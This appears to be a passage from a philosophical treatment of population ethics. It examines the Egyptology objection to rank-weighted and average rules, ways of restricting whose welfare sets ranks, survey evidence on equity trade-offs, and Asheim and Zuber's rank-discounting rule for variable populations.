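One possible complaint behind the objection is that the dead are morally irrelevant. Taken literally, this conflicts with prioritarianism as much as with rank weights. A prioritarian sum over everyone who ever lives includes the Egyptians, and it is higher if they had good lives. Their welfare is irrelevant to present choices only because it adds the same amount to every option. Wilkinson argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that it matters morally whether the ancient Egyptians were happy or suffered, but that our present decisions should not depend on it.

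Death is not the important feature either. Tarsney and colleagues imagine an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child. The Egyptians were alive at the time, but she could not reach them or even know about them, and their welfare seems no more relevant to her decision than to ours. The same goes for people in galaxies too distant to exchange messages with in a lifetime. But we may be able to affect some of the dead. If it is good for people to have their desires satisfied, lighting a candle in the tomb of a Roman general who wanted one could make his life as a whole go better. He would then be an affected person, and separability allows his wishes to count.

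McMahan separates the complaint that the Egyptians' welfare is irrelevant from a second complaint, that we cannot know how well they fared. The missing information makes an average over everyone who ever lives unworkable, but all theories that judge acts by their consequences have this problem to some extent, and a defender could use the available figures as an approximation. McMahan's main objection is that the average would be the wrong thing to look for even if we had complete records.

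Rough information about ranks may be enough to apply the rule. The change for Able and Baker adds 2 to the score if Rick is between them, but subtracts 2 if he is below both and 8 if he is above both. If historians think there is a 60% chance that he was between them, a 30% chance that he was below both and a 10% chance that he was above both, the expected change in the score is −0.2. If the chances are 65%, 30% and 5%, it is +0.3. Expected scores are only one way of extending the rule to uncertain cases, but a decision-maker can use them without knowing Rick's exact level. It is also hard to know how well off living strangers are, so ignorance cannot explain why the Egyptians seem especially irrelevant.

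Parfit's remark about research suggests a third complaint, that finding out about the dead would be worth paying for. Suppose Rick is equally likely to have been at 70 or 10. The expected score is 310 whether or not we make the change. If we could find out his level first, we would make the change only if he was at 70, and the expected score would rise to 311. Baker is the best off in every case and has a weight of 1, so it would be worth taking almost a whole unit of welfare from Baker to pay for an excavation. We would learn nothing from the excavation about how either option affects Able or Baker. Because its findings could affect many later choices, a government might have reason to pay much more.

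This result is striking, but it adds little to the complaint about irrelevance. If Rick's level helps determine which option is better, we should expect to give something up to learn it, as we would for any other relevant fact. People who accept that his level is relevant can accept this too. The calculation mainly helps people who are undecided, by showing them what they would have to accept.

### Whether ranks are as troubling as births

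Under the average rule, the Egyptians' welfare can determine whether it is good for a happy child to be born, even when nobody would lose by it. The generalized Gini rule gives Rick less influence. By the Pareto condition, if Baker lost nothing, raising Able from 50 to 54 would be an improvement whatever Rick's position. Even when Able gains and Baker loses, Rick often makes no difference. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the change is always an improvement if Baker loses less than 6 units and never an improvement if Baker loses more than 12. Rick's position matters only for losses between 6 and 12.

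That range widens as we add people. With eight unaffected people instead of one, and weights running from 10 down to 1, the exchange rate can be anything from 10/9, if all eight are above Baker, to 10, if all eight are between Able and Baker. The unaffected people's welfare levels then determine which outcome is better whenever Baker's loss is between about 4.4 and 40 units. But their influence need not keep growing, since Tarsney and Thomas (2020) argue that various egalitarian theories come to agree with additive ones when the unaffected population is large enough.

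Another difference is that people who care about inequality have a reason to compare one person with another, whereas it is hard to see why anyone should care how a child's birth affects an average, except as a rough guide to something else. McMahan accepts that comparing a child with the average level of its contemporaries might be relevant on grounds of equality, but says that inequality between us and people in the remote past "hardly seems to matter". This view allows ranking Able and Baker among their contemporaries, but not among the Egyptians.

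In one respect, the objection is stronger against rank-dependent rules. Suppose the government can give Able a treatment that Baker has to pay for. If Rick was at 10, the government must explain to Able that it would have provided the treatment if an ancient Egyptian had been better off. No one is owed such an explanation when a couple decides against having a child, because the child never exists. Buchak's defence of rank weights is also least convincing here. It holds that a person's weight reflects how much their welfare contributes to the good of a group, but it is hard to see Able, Baker and an Egyptian who died thousands of years ago as a group with a good of its own.

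So when the unaffected people are completely remote, the objection seems to keep most of its force, though it is now about how to settle a conflict rather than whether a birth is good. It is much weaker when the unaffected people are neighbours.

In *Egalitarianism Is False*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) presses the objection by imagining spirits that live in the air around us and don't affect us. If egalitarianism is true, someone's enjoyment of a film seems to matter more if the spirits are well off, because it then reduces inequality, and less if they are badly off. The example is less damaging to the generalized Gini rule than it looks, because on that rule the enjoyment makes things better in either case if nobody loses by it. The spirits can affect the ranking only when one person's enjoyment competes with somebody else's.

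The same essay raises a parallel complaint that, under prioritarianism, the value of eating a cake today would depend on how happy someone was in dreams they had as an infant and have since forgotten. Suppose g is the square root and we can give either 4 units to Ann or 4.5 units to Bob, whose lifetime level is 36. If a miserable infancy leaves Ann's lifetime level at 25, helping her adds 0.385 to the score, while helping Bob adds 0.364. If a happy infancy puts her at 36, helping her adds only 0.325, so helping Bob adds more. Prioritarians could therefore have reason to pay for research into Ann's infancy, even if she remembers none of it.

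Prioritarians can reply that Ann's infancy is part of the life of someone with a stake in the choice, whereas Rick has no stake. This is a real difference, but it means they must object to rank weights for making present choices depend on the past of people with no stake in them, not just for making those choices depend on a past that nobody can change.

A similar argument has become important in a debate about tiny probabilities. Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a large enough good, however small the chance, is better than a modest good for certain. Wilkinson grants that this may seem deeply implausible, but argues that if we reject it, which of two present gambles is better will sometimes depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Jeffrey Russell showed that if betterness is transitive, stochastic dominance conflicts with the most obvious principle to appeal to here, that adding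 the same uncertain background to two gambles never changes their ranking. Stochastic dominance ranks one gamble above another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Wilkinson therefore uses a weaker principle, which applies only when the background is probabilistically independent of the gambles, as events in Egypt usually are. So we cannot accept every principle that the Egypt example seems to support. Separability for outcomes does not have this problem, because prioritarian rules satisfy it consistently.

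### What people judge

Philosophers usually rely on their own reactions to these cases. Economists have asked larger groups about related choices, mostly to find out how much weight people give to the worse off. Bleichrodt, Doctor and Stolk (2005), in *A nonparametric elicitation of the equity-efficiency trade-off in cost-utility analysis*, analysed the answers of 65 students and 179 members of the Dutch public. Participants chose between two treatments for a cohort of newborns with an unspecified disease. Outcomes were measured in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Each treatment gave one part of the cohort more QALYs than the other.

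The researchers fitted the hybrid rule, with QALYs in place of welfare, to separate the effect of rank weights from that of a concave g. They first asked how many extra QALYs for the better-off half would be as good as raising the worse-off half from 5 to 8 QALYs. The typical answer was about 5, and it stayed about the same as the better-off half's level rose from 10 towards 40. If g were strongly concave, the answer should have grown, because each extra QALY for the better-off half would have counted for less. The typical answers therefore implied that g was close to a straight line. The priority for the worse off came mainly from the rank weights, which gave the better-off half only about 0.4 of the total weight.

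This is some evidence that people's priorities depend on who is worse off and not just on how badly off they are. But many participants seemed to pay too little attention to group size. About 39% of the students and 54% of the public gave too much weight to a group when it was small, whether it was the better-off or the worse-off one. The study also cannot show whether bystanders matter, because everyone in the cohort belonged to one of the two groups and the choice affected both.

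Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, put a similar choice to a representative sample of Dutch adults. Of the 1,101 who finished, 472 passed the checks on comprehension and consistency. One group could expect 62 health-adjusted years of life and the other 74. The first programme added 3 years for the worse-off group and 7 for the better-off group. The second added 3 years for the better-off group and 8 for the worse-off group, with the latter gain falling by one year per question until it reached 2. About 89% of participants were willing to give up some total health to reduce inequality. The median participant stopped choosing the second programme when its gain for the worse-off group fell from 5 years to 4.

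If we take the point of indifference to be 4.5 years, this person thinks an extra 1.5 years for the worse-off group would make up for the better-off group's loss of 4. The generalized Gini rule fits this answer with weights of 8 and 3, which give both programmes a score of 763. A prioritarian rule from the Atkinson family fits it equally well with a γ of 5.36. Robson and colleagues point out that choices of this kind cannot show which rule best describes people's preferences, so researchers have to assume one in advance. The two rules could give different answers if there were a third group that neither programme affected, but the experiment had only two groups.

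Some researchers have come closer to testing separability itself. In *Measurement of Income Inequality*, Amiel and Cowell (1992) used numerical and verbal questions to ask whether students accept the standard assumptions about inequality. One is decomposability. Roughly, if two groups have the same size and total income, merging each with the same third group should not change which is more unequal. The Gini coefficient violates this condition. It ranks the incomes (0, 6, 6) and (2, 2, 8) as equally unequal, but if we add a person with an income of 6 to each group, it ranks the first as more equal, and if we instead add a person with an income of 1, it ranks the second as more equal.

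Amiel and Cowell found that not all students accepted decomposability, and not all accepted the principle of transfers, the counterpart of Pigou-Dalton for income inequality. The 1,108 respondents, in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany, often gave answers that were hard to reconcile with one another. Even a consistent rejection of decomposability would not count directly against separability, because decomposability concerns which distribution of income is more unequal. Someone could think that a third group changes which distribution is more unequal without changing which outcome is better.

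In the most direct test, Turpcu, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2012, *How to aggregate health?*) asked 345 students to choose between two treatments with different effects on a group of patients. The questions differed only in the health of the patients whom the choice did not affect, so separability requires the same choice each time. When the description only implied that these patients would fare the same under both treatments, 44% of responses violated separability in the first experiment and 31% in the second. When the description stated this outright, violations fell to 28% and 8%.

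The fall suggests that many of the violations came from failing to notice that some patients were unaffected, rather than from believing they mattered. Some may also have been slips, since anyone answering at random would answer a pair of questions differently half the time. But the unaffected people were patients in the same decision problem, so even the remaining violations need not conflict with the Egyptology intuition. A better test would ask people to choose between Able's gain and Baker's loss, once with Rick at 70 and once with him at 10, and describe Rick to some as a neighbour and to others as an ancient Egyptian.

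## Restricting whose welfare sets the ranks

Someone who favours rank weights but does not want to consider the ancient Egyptians' welfare can leave them out of the reference group, the set of people among whom we assign ranks. If Able and Baker's ranks depend only on their contemporaries, Rick's welfare can affect those ranks if he lives next door but not if he lived in ancient Egypt. It is hard to find a boundary that is justified and does not cause worse problems than the one it solves.

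### How far the intuition reaches

The narrowest lesson of the Egyptology objection is that the welfare of the long dead has no bearing on present choices. Wilkinson draws a broader one, that events have no bearing on a choice if they are causally isolated from it and unrelated to it, wherever and whenever they happen. Wilkinson expresses this with a formal principle that is broader still. Under this principle, outcome A is at least as good as outcome B exactly when A with some further events C added is at least as good as B with C added. C could include the lives of ancient Egyptians or of the people next door.

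Wilkinson cites a proof in Thomas's *Separability and Population Ethics* (2022) that this principle leads to an additive rule, given a few other assumptions. The assumptions are that only people's welfare matters, that it does not matter who has which level, that a one-person world is better when that person is better off, and that the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. Anyone who accepts all of these and still wants rank weights must deny that the principle holds for neighbours. Tarsney and colleagues think someone can do so and still find the original objection troubling.

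But a list of welfare levels does not show who is remote. As the case of Nora and Rick showed, anonymity lets us swap a neighbour's level with an Egyptian's, so a rule that ignores one must ignore the other. A restricted rule therefore needs more information, such as who stands to gain or lose, when people were born, or whom they deal with.

### Only the people affected

Buchak considers a version of Parfit's divided world in which Ann and Bob do not know that Cecil exists, and he does not know about them. It seems odd that Cecil's level could determine whether option A (Ann at 125, Bob at 200) is better than option B (Ann at 100, Bob at 300). Buchak replies that overall good is always the good of some set of people, so we have to say for whom an option is better. For all three people, A is better if Cecil is at 150 and B is better if he is at 0, as in the opening example. For Ann and Bob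 alone, the answer does not depend on Cecil's level.

To find that answer, we need weights for two people. The importance function I(p) = p², which gives three people weights in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, gives two people weights in the ratio 3 : 1. Option A then scores 3 × 125 + 200 = 575 and option B scores 3 × 100 + 300 = 600, so B is better for the pair. Under A, Bob loses four units for every unit Ann gains, so A is better whenever the worse-off person's weight is more than four times the other's. The steeper function I(p) = p³ gives weights in the ratio 7 : 1, so A is better, with a score of 1,075 to B's 1,000.

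Buchak sees nothing wrong with Cecil's influence on what is better for all three, since he is one of them. The drawback, if there is one, is that we must always ask whose good to promote. Buchak points out that we already face this question when something is good for our family but bad for our country, or good for our country but bad for humanity.

The comparison is imperfect because, when a family's interests conflict with a country's, some people outside the family usually stand to lose, and we can ask how much. But if Cecil is at 150 either way, B is better for Ann and Bob as a pair, while A is better for the three as a group. Buchak recognises this and explains it by the different positions that Ann and Bob occupy in the two groups. Even so, a decision-maker choosing between the groups can't weigh Cecil's losses against the pair's gains, because Cecil loses nothing.

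Buchak leaves open whether we should promote the good of the people with something at stake, of our present society, of everyone alive now or in the future, or of humanity as a whole. The first option excludes the Egyptians without any explicit restriction by time or place. Buchak notes that it amounts to a view discussed by Alex Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey. On that view, as in Adler's framework, only people with something at stake have claims, but the strength of a claim increases with how much worse off its holder is than the people whose interests conflict with theirs.

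If the reference group contains only the people affected, however, it changes from one comparison to the next, and the results may not fit together. Consider three options:

| Option | Ann | Bob | Cecil |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| K | 11 | 18 | 30 |
| L | 11 | 20 | 26 |

Each pair of options leaves one person unaffected, so we compare the other two people's levels with weights of 3 and 1. Between J and K, only Ann and Bob are affected, and K wins by 51 to 50. Between K and L, only Bob and Cecil are affected, and L wins by 86 to 84. Between L and J, only Ann and Cecil are affected, and J wins by 60 to 59. So K is better than J, L is better than K, and J is better than L.

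The cycle arises because the weights don't multiply. Ann's welfare counts three times as much as Bob's, and Bob's counts three times as much as Cecil's, which suggests that Ann's should count nine times as much as Cecil's. But when Ann and Cecil are the only people affected, hers counts only three times as much.

We could instead include everyone whose level differs between any of the available options. If J, K and L are all available, this group contains all three people. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, L scores 141, J scores 140 and K scores 139, so we should choose L. But if K becomes unavailable, Bob drops out of the group, and J beats L. Removing the lowest-scoring option therefore changes which of the other two we should choose. Some philosophers accept this kind of dependence in a theory of how to choose between people's claims. Buchak sets such views aside when discussing how good outcomes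 are. A defender who accepts it can leave out the Egyptians' welfare, but has to take account of options that nobody will choose.

A fixed reference group, such as the citizens of one country, avoids the cycle, but the rule must then count affected outsiders some other way. If people without a rank have no weight, a policy that ruins a million foreigners and slightly benefits one citizen counts as an improvement.

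### Only the living and the future

We might instead exclude the dead, on the grounds that we can do nothing for them. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) states such a condition, called independence of the utilities of the dead. *Intertemporal Social Evaluation* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2005) adapts it to a fixed population. Suppose some people live and die before any of the others are born, and their welfare, birth dates and lengths of life are the same in two outcomes. The adapted condition requires that their level of welfare not affect how the two outcomes are ranked.

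This is much weaker than separability. It does not apply to unaffected people who are still alive, and it has no effect if every generation overlaps with the others. It also lets a living person's past count, since their welfare level covers their whole life. It seems to be just what a defender of rank weights needs to ignore the Egyptians but not the neighbours.

But Blackorby and colleagues prove that this combination is impossible if we also accept continuity, anonymity and a version of the Pareto condition that ignores dates. On that version, two outcomes are equally good if everyone has the same lifetime welfare in both, even if people are born at different times. We can follow the main step of the proof with Ann, Bob and Cecil, assuming that they are contemporaries and that nobody lives longer than 120 years:

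1. Start with options A and B, with Cecil at 150. In both, move Ann's and Bob's births to more than 120 years after Cecil's, without changing anyone's lifetime welfare. By Pareto, each new outcome is as good as the one it replaces.
2. Cecil now dies before Ann and Bob are born. We can therefore lower him from 150 to 0 in both outcomes without changing their ranking.
3. Move Ann's and Bob's births back to their original dates. By Pareto, this makes neither outcome better or worse.

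The three people are contemporaries again, and Cecil's welfare has fallen from 150 to 0 without affecting the ranking of A and B. The generalized Gini rule reverses its ranking after this change, so it violates at least one of the conditions. The same steps work for any group of unaffected people, which establishes full separability, and the earlier theorem then implies an additive rule. The 1995 paper reaches a similar result for populations that vary in size. Unlike the argument about Nora, this one doesn't need a remote person at the start, because it creates one by changing when people are born.

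An obvious objection is that Ann could not have been born a century later. Blackorby and colleagues answer that birth dates can vary by a few months, because pregnancies vary in length, and that this is enough for their results. For anyone who thinks even a small change in birth date would produce a different person, they suggest a stronger condition that combines Pareto with anonymity. Under this condition, two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same welfare levels, whoever has them and whenever they live. The people born in the later century then need not be Ann and Bob. This answer works only for someone who already thinks generations should be interchangeable.

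A defender of the restriction can deny that dates are irrelevant, since moving Cecil into the past removes him from the reference group. Blackorby and colleagues also reply to this. Suppose an outcome is better if Cecil is born earlier, even though everyone's lifetime welfare is the same. By continuity, it is still better if he also loses a tiny amount of welfare. The rule therefore counts a change as an improvement even though it harms one person and benefits nobody.

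They also show that an additive rule follows even if we apply Pareto only to outcomes with the same birth dates, though g may then vary with a person's birth date. This result is easier to resist because it assumes that we can make up for a change in Cecil's birth date by adjusting his welfare, and that the same adjustment works whatever other people's welfare levels are. On a rank-dependent rule restricted to the living, removing Cecil from the group matters more if his welfare is between Ann's and Bob's than if it is below both. Defenders of such a rule therefore have an independent reason to reject the assumption.

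Excluding people as they die also makes the ranking change over time. Suppose Cecil is at 150 and will die tonight whatever we do. Option A is better today, but B will be better tomorrow, when only Ann and Bob remain in the group. A government that followed the rule would begin to carry out A and then abandon it, although it knew in advance that Cecil would die and his death made no difference to Ann or Bob.

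### Ignoring how the dead lived, or that they lived

We can leave out the dead by ignoring only their welfare, or by ignoring both their welfare and their number. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson illustrate the difference in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (2001) by adding Euclid to one of Parfit's examples. A single parent has a disabled child whose welfare will be 0 without extra resources. If the parent spends the resources on this child, the parent's welfare will be 6 and the child's 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that child, the parent's welfare will be 6, the first child's 0 and the second child's 6. Euclid is long dead, and his welfare is the same in both cases.

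Under the average rule, the better choice depends on how well Euclid lived, as it did with the Egyptians. If Euclid's welfare was 4, helping the first child gives the higher average (5 versus 4), but if it was −10, having the second child does (0.50 versus 0.33).

A rule's verdict can depend on whether Euclid existed even if it doesn't depend on his welfare level. Suppose a rule adds up everyone's welfare but subtracts 2 for each person after the third. If Euclid existed at any level e, helping the first child scores 11 + e. Having the second child brings the number of people to four, so it scores only 12 + e − 2 = 10 + e. If Euclid never existed, the scores are 11 and 12, and having the second child is better. Under this rule, discovering one more ancient skeleton could change what the parent should do, even if we learned nothing about how that person had lived.

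Blackorby and colleagues call a condition utility independence if it requires only that the welfare of unaffected people be irrelevant. Existence independence, defined earlier, requires their number to be irrelevant as well. To choose between the two, Blackorby and colleagues imagine humans who settle on a planet of a distant star and permanently lose contact with Earth. Under existence independence, the colonists can decide what to do without considering Earth, but under utility independence alone, they may need to know how many people live there. Blackorby and colleagues find existence independence more attractive, but accept that someone who cares about the total number of people who ever live could defend the weaker condition.

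Broome draws a similar distinction in two chapters of *Weighing Lives*. *Separability of Lives* (2004) covers a constant population and relies on the principle of personal good, a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. *Separability of People* (2004) defends a stronger condition that allows for people who might not exist. This condition holds only if the critical level for adding a person is the same in all contexts. In the parent's case, that level is 0 for a third person and 2 for a fourth, so it depends on whether Euclid is counted.

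The distinction is harder to maintain with rank weights. Everyone we count has a place in the order that depends on how well off they were, so a rank-dependent rule can't count the dead and ignore their welfare unless we assign their places arbitrarily.

### Only contemporaries

A reference group based on when people are born does not change as its members die. The philosopher Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, proposes this restriction for the average rule rather than for rank weights. We work out the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period, such as a year, and add up the averages:

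V = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Here aₜ is the average for people born in period t. A child born this year can raise or lower this year's average, but not the average for any year in ancient Egypt. Grill offers the view mainly for evaluating future lives.

Grill counts people in the year of their birth because other methods can count an early death as an improvement. Suppose we instead count people in every year of their lives and add up the yearly averages. One person lives for 80 years and has a lifetime level of 90. Another could live for 80 years at a lifetime level of 50, or die at 70 with a lifetime level of 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 in each of the 80 years, for a total of 5,600. If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, for a total of 5,730. The early death raises the score, though it is bad for the person who dies and does nothing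 for the other. If we count both people only in their year of birth, the death lowers the average for that year.

The boundaries between years are still arbitrary, since a baby born just before midnight on New Year's Eve may have more in common with babies born the next day than with those born the previous January. Grill suggests a moving average over the 15 years on either side of each year. This makes the boundaries less sharp but does not explain why people born 15 years apart should affect the value of each other's lives when people born 50 years apart should not.

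Grill finds the Egyptology objection convincing for people who already exist, since it seems wrong that somebody's life should have less value because their brother is happier. The objection seems weaker to him for future people, whose lives may have value mainly as part of how well their generation fares. For example, if we set up a trust fund for someone who will be born in 2207, and then learn that twice as many people will be born that year as we thought, Grill does not find it implausible that the benefit is worth only half as much.

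Tarsney and colleagues reply that being born at about the same time does not make one life relevant to another, as their cases of the ancient Mesoamerican and the distant galaxies suggest. If animals count, a couple might have reason to delay having a happy child until after a year when vast numbers of cicadas hatch, so that the child would affect the average more. On the collective value of a generation, they think that a club or a company might have interests of its own, but that the set of people born in a given year does not. The same doubt applies to Buchak's view that each set of people has a good of its own, at least when the members have nothing else in common.

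Time is also a poor boundary over very long distances. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, and so about whether a birth on Earth and a birth in another galaxy belong to the same year. On Grill's view, either the value of an outcome depends on the observer's speed, or one observer's dating of events is morally privileged. This makes no practical difference to people on Earth, but it adds to the doubt about whether being contemporaries is what matters.

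Tarsney and colleagues' most serious objection is that the score can rise when everyone is worse off. They imagine three people, whom we can call Ida, Jan and Kit:

| | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Born in period 1 | Jan 21, Kit 31 | Kit 30 |
| Born in period 2 | Ida 11 | Ida 10, Jan 20 |
| Average in period 1 | 26 | 30 |
| Average in period 2 | 11 | 15 |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

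In the second outcome, Jan is born in period 2 instead of period 1, and all three people lose one unit. Jan is below the period 1 average but above the period 2 average, so the change raises both averages by more than the losses lower them. If a person's date of birth is essential to who they are, the later Jan is a different person, but one who is worse off than the original Jan, and Ida and Kit still lose.

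Replacing the averages with rank weights does not help, whether or not the weights are divided by their sum. If each period's score is a weighted average, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 when two people are born in it, the total rises from 34.5 to 42.5. Now suppose the weights are 3 and 1, without dividing by their sum. If two people at 20 and 30 are born in different years, each is the best off in their year and gets a weight of 1, so the total is 50. If they are born in the same year and each loses a unit, the total is 3 × 19 + 29 = 86. In both versions, a person's weight depends on who else is born at the same time, so a change of date can make up for a loss of welfare. Blackorby and colleagues predicted this problem for rules that depend on dates.

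### Only people with some relation to one another

A relational egalitarian, like the one Tarsney and colleagues describe, compares only people who have some significant relationship to each other. This boundary seems less arbitrary than a cutoff date, because the reason for comparing people also determines whom we should compare. If Ann and Bob live under the same laws, she can ask why those laws leave her with so much less than him, but she can't ask this about an ancient Egyptian, who didn't live under them.

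Some relational egalitarians, however, object to inequality because it damages people's ability to relate as equals. As Buchak points out, people's welfare levels can already include this damage, so it gives us no further reason to weight people by rank. To justify a reference group, relational egalitarians must hold that inequality between associates is unfair apart from any harm it does them.

Some people are linked only through others. Ann may trade with Bob, and Bob with Cecil, even though Ann and Cecil have nothing to do with each other. Any group that contains Bob will then either leave out one of his trading partners or put Ann and Cecil together. If we include everyone linked by a chain of such relations, the group may go back to ancient Egypt. Any rule that adds up group averages requires the population to be divided into separate groups, and Tarsney and colleagues conclude that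 significant relations cannot divide it this way. A rule that assigns ranks within each group and then adds up the groups' scores has the same difficulty.

One way around it is to compare pairs of people instead of forming groups. With odd-number weights, the generalized Gini rule subtracts a penalty based on the gaps between every pair of people. A relational version could count only the gaps between people who are related:

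total welfare − c × (sum of the gaps between related people)

Suppose that c is 0.4 and that Ann trades with Bob and Bob trades with Cecil. If Cecil is at 150, option A is better, by 425 to 410. If he is at 400, option B is better, by 680 to 615. Cecil still affects the ranking, but now because Bob trades with him. If Cecil also trades with a fourth person, who doesn't trade with Ann or Bob, the gap between Cecil and that person is the same under both options and cancels out. Unaffected people, including the Egyptians, therefore influence the ranking only if they are directly related to someone the choice affects.

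This rule avoids the objection about chains, but it has other drawbacks. If Bob is better off than both his trading partners, each unit he gains widens two gaps, so c must be below 0.5 for his gain to count as an improvement. If anyone in the population has a thousand partners, c must be below 0.001 to guarantee that this person's gains count as improvements. The gap between two people who trade only with each other then has almost no weight.

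The rule also violates Pigou-Dalton. Suppose Ann is at 50 and her only associate is at 20, while Cecil is at 100 and his only associate is at 200. Moving 10 units from Cecil to Ann narrows the gap between them, but that doesn't count because they are not associates. The transfer also widens the gap between each of them and their own associate, so with c at 0.4 the score falls from 318 to 310. A relational egalitarian could add a separate priority for people at low levels, but it would have to outweigh the widened gaps.

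Finally, our choices can affect who is related to whom. If Ann is at 50 and Bob is at 150 and they trade with each other, the score is 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 160. If a government closes the border between them and each loses 5 units, the penalty disappears and the score rises to 190. As with the birth cohorts, the outcome in which everyone is worse off ranks higher. We can prevent this by using only the relations that exist before the choice. But then the ranking of the same two outcomes will change whenever people begin or stop trading with each other, much as the ranking restricted to the living changed when Cecil died.

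## Rank-discounting when the number of people can change

Defenders of rank weights can accept that the better option sometimes depends on unaffected people, including the dead, instead of looking for a boundary. They then need to show that separability has worse consequences. Their best evidence comes from choices that affect how many people will exist. There, prioritarians can ignore unaffected people completely only if they accept existence independence, which makes both the number and the welfare of those people irrelevant.

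### Low and high critical levels

Rules that satisfy existence independence must have the same critical level, c, whoever else exists. The standard rule of this kind is critical-level prioritarianism:

(g(w₁) − g(c)) + (g(w₂) − g(c)) + … + (g(wₙ) − g(c))

Suppose that c is 0, the level of a neutral life, and that g(w) = w, which gives no priority to the worse off. Then ten people at 100 score 1,000, and 1,001 people at 1 score 1,001. This is an example of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Giving priority to the worse off makes the problem worse, because with the square root as g, the ten people score only 100, and 101 people at 1 outweigh them.

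Raising c to 5 avoids this, because each person at 1 then lowers the score by 4. But a population of 263 people at 1 scores −1,052, which ranks below ten people at −100, who score −1,050. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the very sadistic conclusion, which says that for any population with terrible lives, some population whose lives are all worth living is worse. A milder version of the repugnant conclusion also remains, since 951 people at 6 rank above ten people at 100.

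Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, trace both conclusions to the fact that the rule changes the score by the same amount for each extra person at a given level. Enough such people can therefore outweigh anything.

Prioritarians could give up existence independence and keep separability only for fixed populations. Ranking outcomes by the average of g(welfare) does this, and it avoids both conclusions. But it ranks one person at 101 above any number of people at 100, which is the reversed repugnant conclusion. It also counts adding someone at −10 as an improvement if everyone else is at −20.

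Other ways of trading numbers against welfare don't remove the difficulty. Asheim and Zuber consider every rule that ranks populations of the same size as a prioritarian would. They add the weak condition that, for some number of terrible lives, adding them is never better than adding any number of lives worth living. We can choose a large population at slightly above 100 so that adding the terrible lives makes the outcome exactly as good as one of the same size with everyone at 100. By the condition, adding any number of people at 0.5 instead is at least as good. But if we add enough of them, the outcome is worse than one of the same size with everyone at 1. So a huge population at 1 is better than the smaller one at 100. A prioritarian must therefore accept either the repugnant conclusion or a rule on which adding terrible lives, however many and however bad, can be better than adding lives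 worth living. This is an objection to separability itself, not just to existence independence.

### The two tyrannies

Marc Fleurbaey and the economist Bertil Tungodden describe a similar dilemma for fixed populations. In what they call the tyranny of aggregation, tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a large loss to the worst off. If g is the square root, lowering one person from 25 to 1 subtracts 4 from the score, and raising 801 people from 10,000 to 10,001 adds slightly more than 4. In the tyranny of non-aggregation, a small gain to the worst-off person justifies sacrifices by any number of others, as it does under leximin.

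The two tyrannies have opposite implications for the future. Suppose all generations will be equally well off, and the present one could make a sacrifice that benefits every later generation by the same amount. Prioritarians must favour the sacrifice if there will be enough later generations, while supporters of leximin can never favour it.

Asheim and Zuber connect the first tyranny with the repugnant and very sadistic conclusions, in which small contributions add up without limit. They connect the second with the reversed repugnant conclusion, in which extra people cannot make up for even a slightly lower level of welfare.

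Rank weights do not automatically avoid the tyrannies. With odd-number weights in a population of a million, raising the best-off half by a thousandth of a unit each adds 250 million to the score. Raising the worst-off person by 100 units adds only about 200 million, even if that person is still at the bottom afterwards. The odd-number weights satisfy replication invariance, which requires the ranking of two outcomes to stay the same when everyone in both is copied the same number of times. Asheim and Zuber prove that every replication-invariant rule in a broad family of rank-dependent rules, which includes the prioritarian ones, leads to one tyranny or the other. To avoid both, a person's weight has to depend on the number of people who are worse off, rather than on their share of the population.

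### Weights that shrink by a constant factor

Asheim and Zuber's own rule, rank-discounting, does this. If s₁ is the lowest level, s₂ the next lowest and so on, the score is

b(f(s₁) − f(c)) + b²(f(s₂) − f(c)) + … + bⁿ(f(sₙ) − f(c)), with 0 < b < 1

The function f plays the same part as g in the hybrid rule, and again does not have to be concave.

Suppose b is 0.9, f(w) = w and c is 0. The weights are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and they add up to less than 9 however many people there are. Ten lives at 100 score about 586, while any number of lives at 1 scores below 9, so the rule avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the reversed one, because a single life at 101 scores only 90.9, less than the ten lives at 100. If we raise c to 5, each added life at 1 lowers the score, but a population of such lives never scores below −36. One life at −100 scores −94.5, so no number of lives at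 1 is worse than it.

More people can still make up for lower welfare, within limits. Ten people at welfare level 100 rank below 42 people at level 66, but above any number of people at level 65.

Asheim and Zuber compare this rule with the main alternatives. Leximin compares populations of different sizes by matching people in order, starting with the worst off in each. The extra people in the larger population matter only if all the others tie.

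| Rule | Avoids the repugnant conclusion | Avoids the very sadistic conclusion | Avoids the reversed repugnant conclusion | Adding a life below 0 always makes things worse | Adding a life above 0 never makes things worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian total, c = 0 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prioritarian total, c above 0 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Prioritarian average | yes | yes | no | no | no |
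| Leximin with a critical level | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rank-discounting | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

How well the rule blocks the repugnant conclusion depends on b and on the size of the population. When b is 0.9, the worst-off person counts about 34,000 times as much as the hundredth from the bottom, so for a world of billions b would have to be much closer to 1. If b is one billionth less than 1, the weights add up to about a billion, and ten billion people at 100 rank above any number at 1. But a million people at 100 rank below 106 million at 1. Asheim and Zuber define the repugnant conclusion as a claim about every starting population, so a rule avoids it if populations above a certain size can't be outranked in this way. This is a reasonable reading, since Parfit's own example began with at least ten billion people, but it will not satisfy someone who finds the conclusion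 just as repugnant for a million.

Asheim and Zuber developed the rule partly for climate policy, where economists usually give people less weight the later they live. If each generation is better off than the last, rank-discounting has the same effect. But if climate change leaves later people worse off than us, they get more weight than we do.

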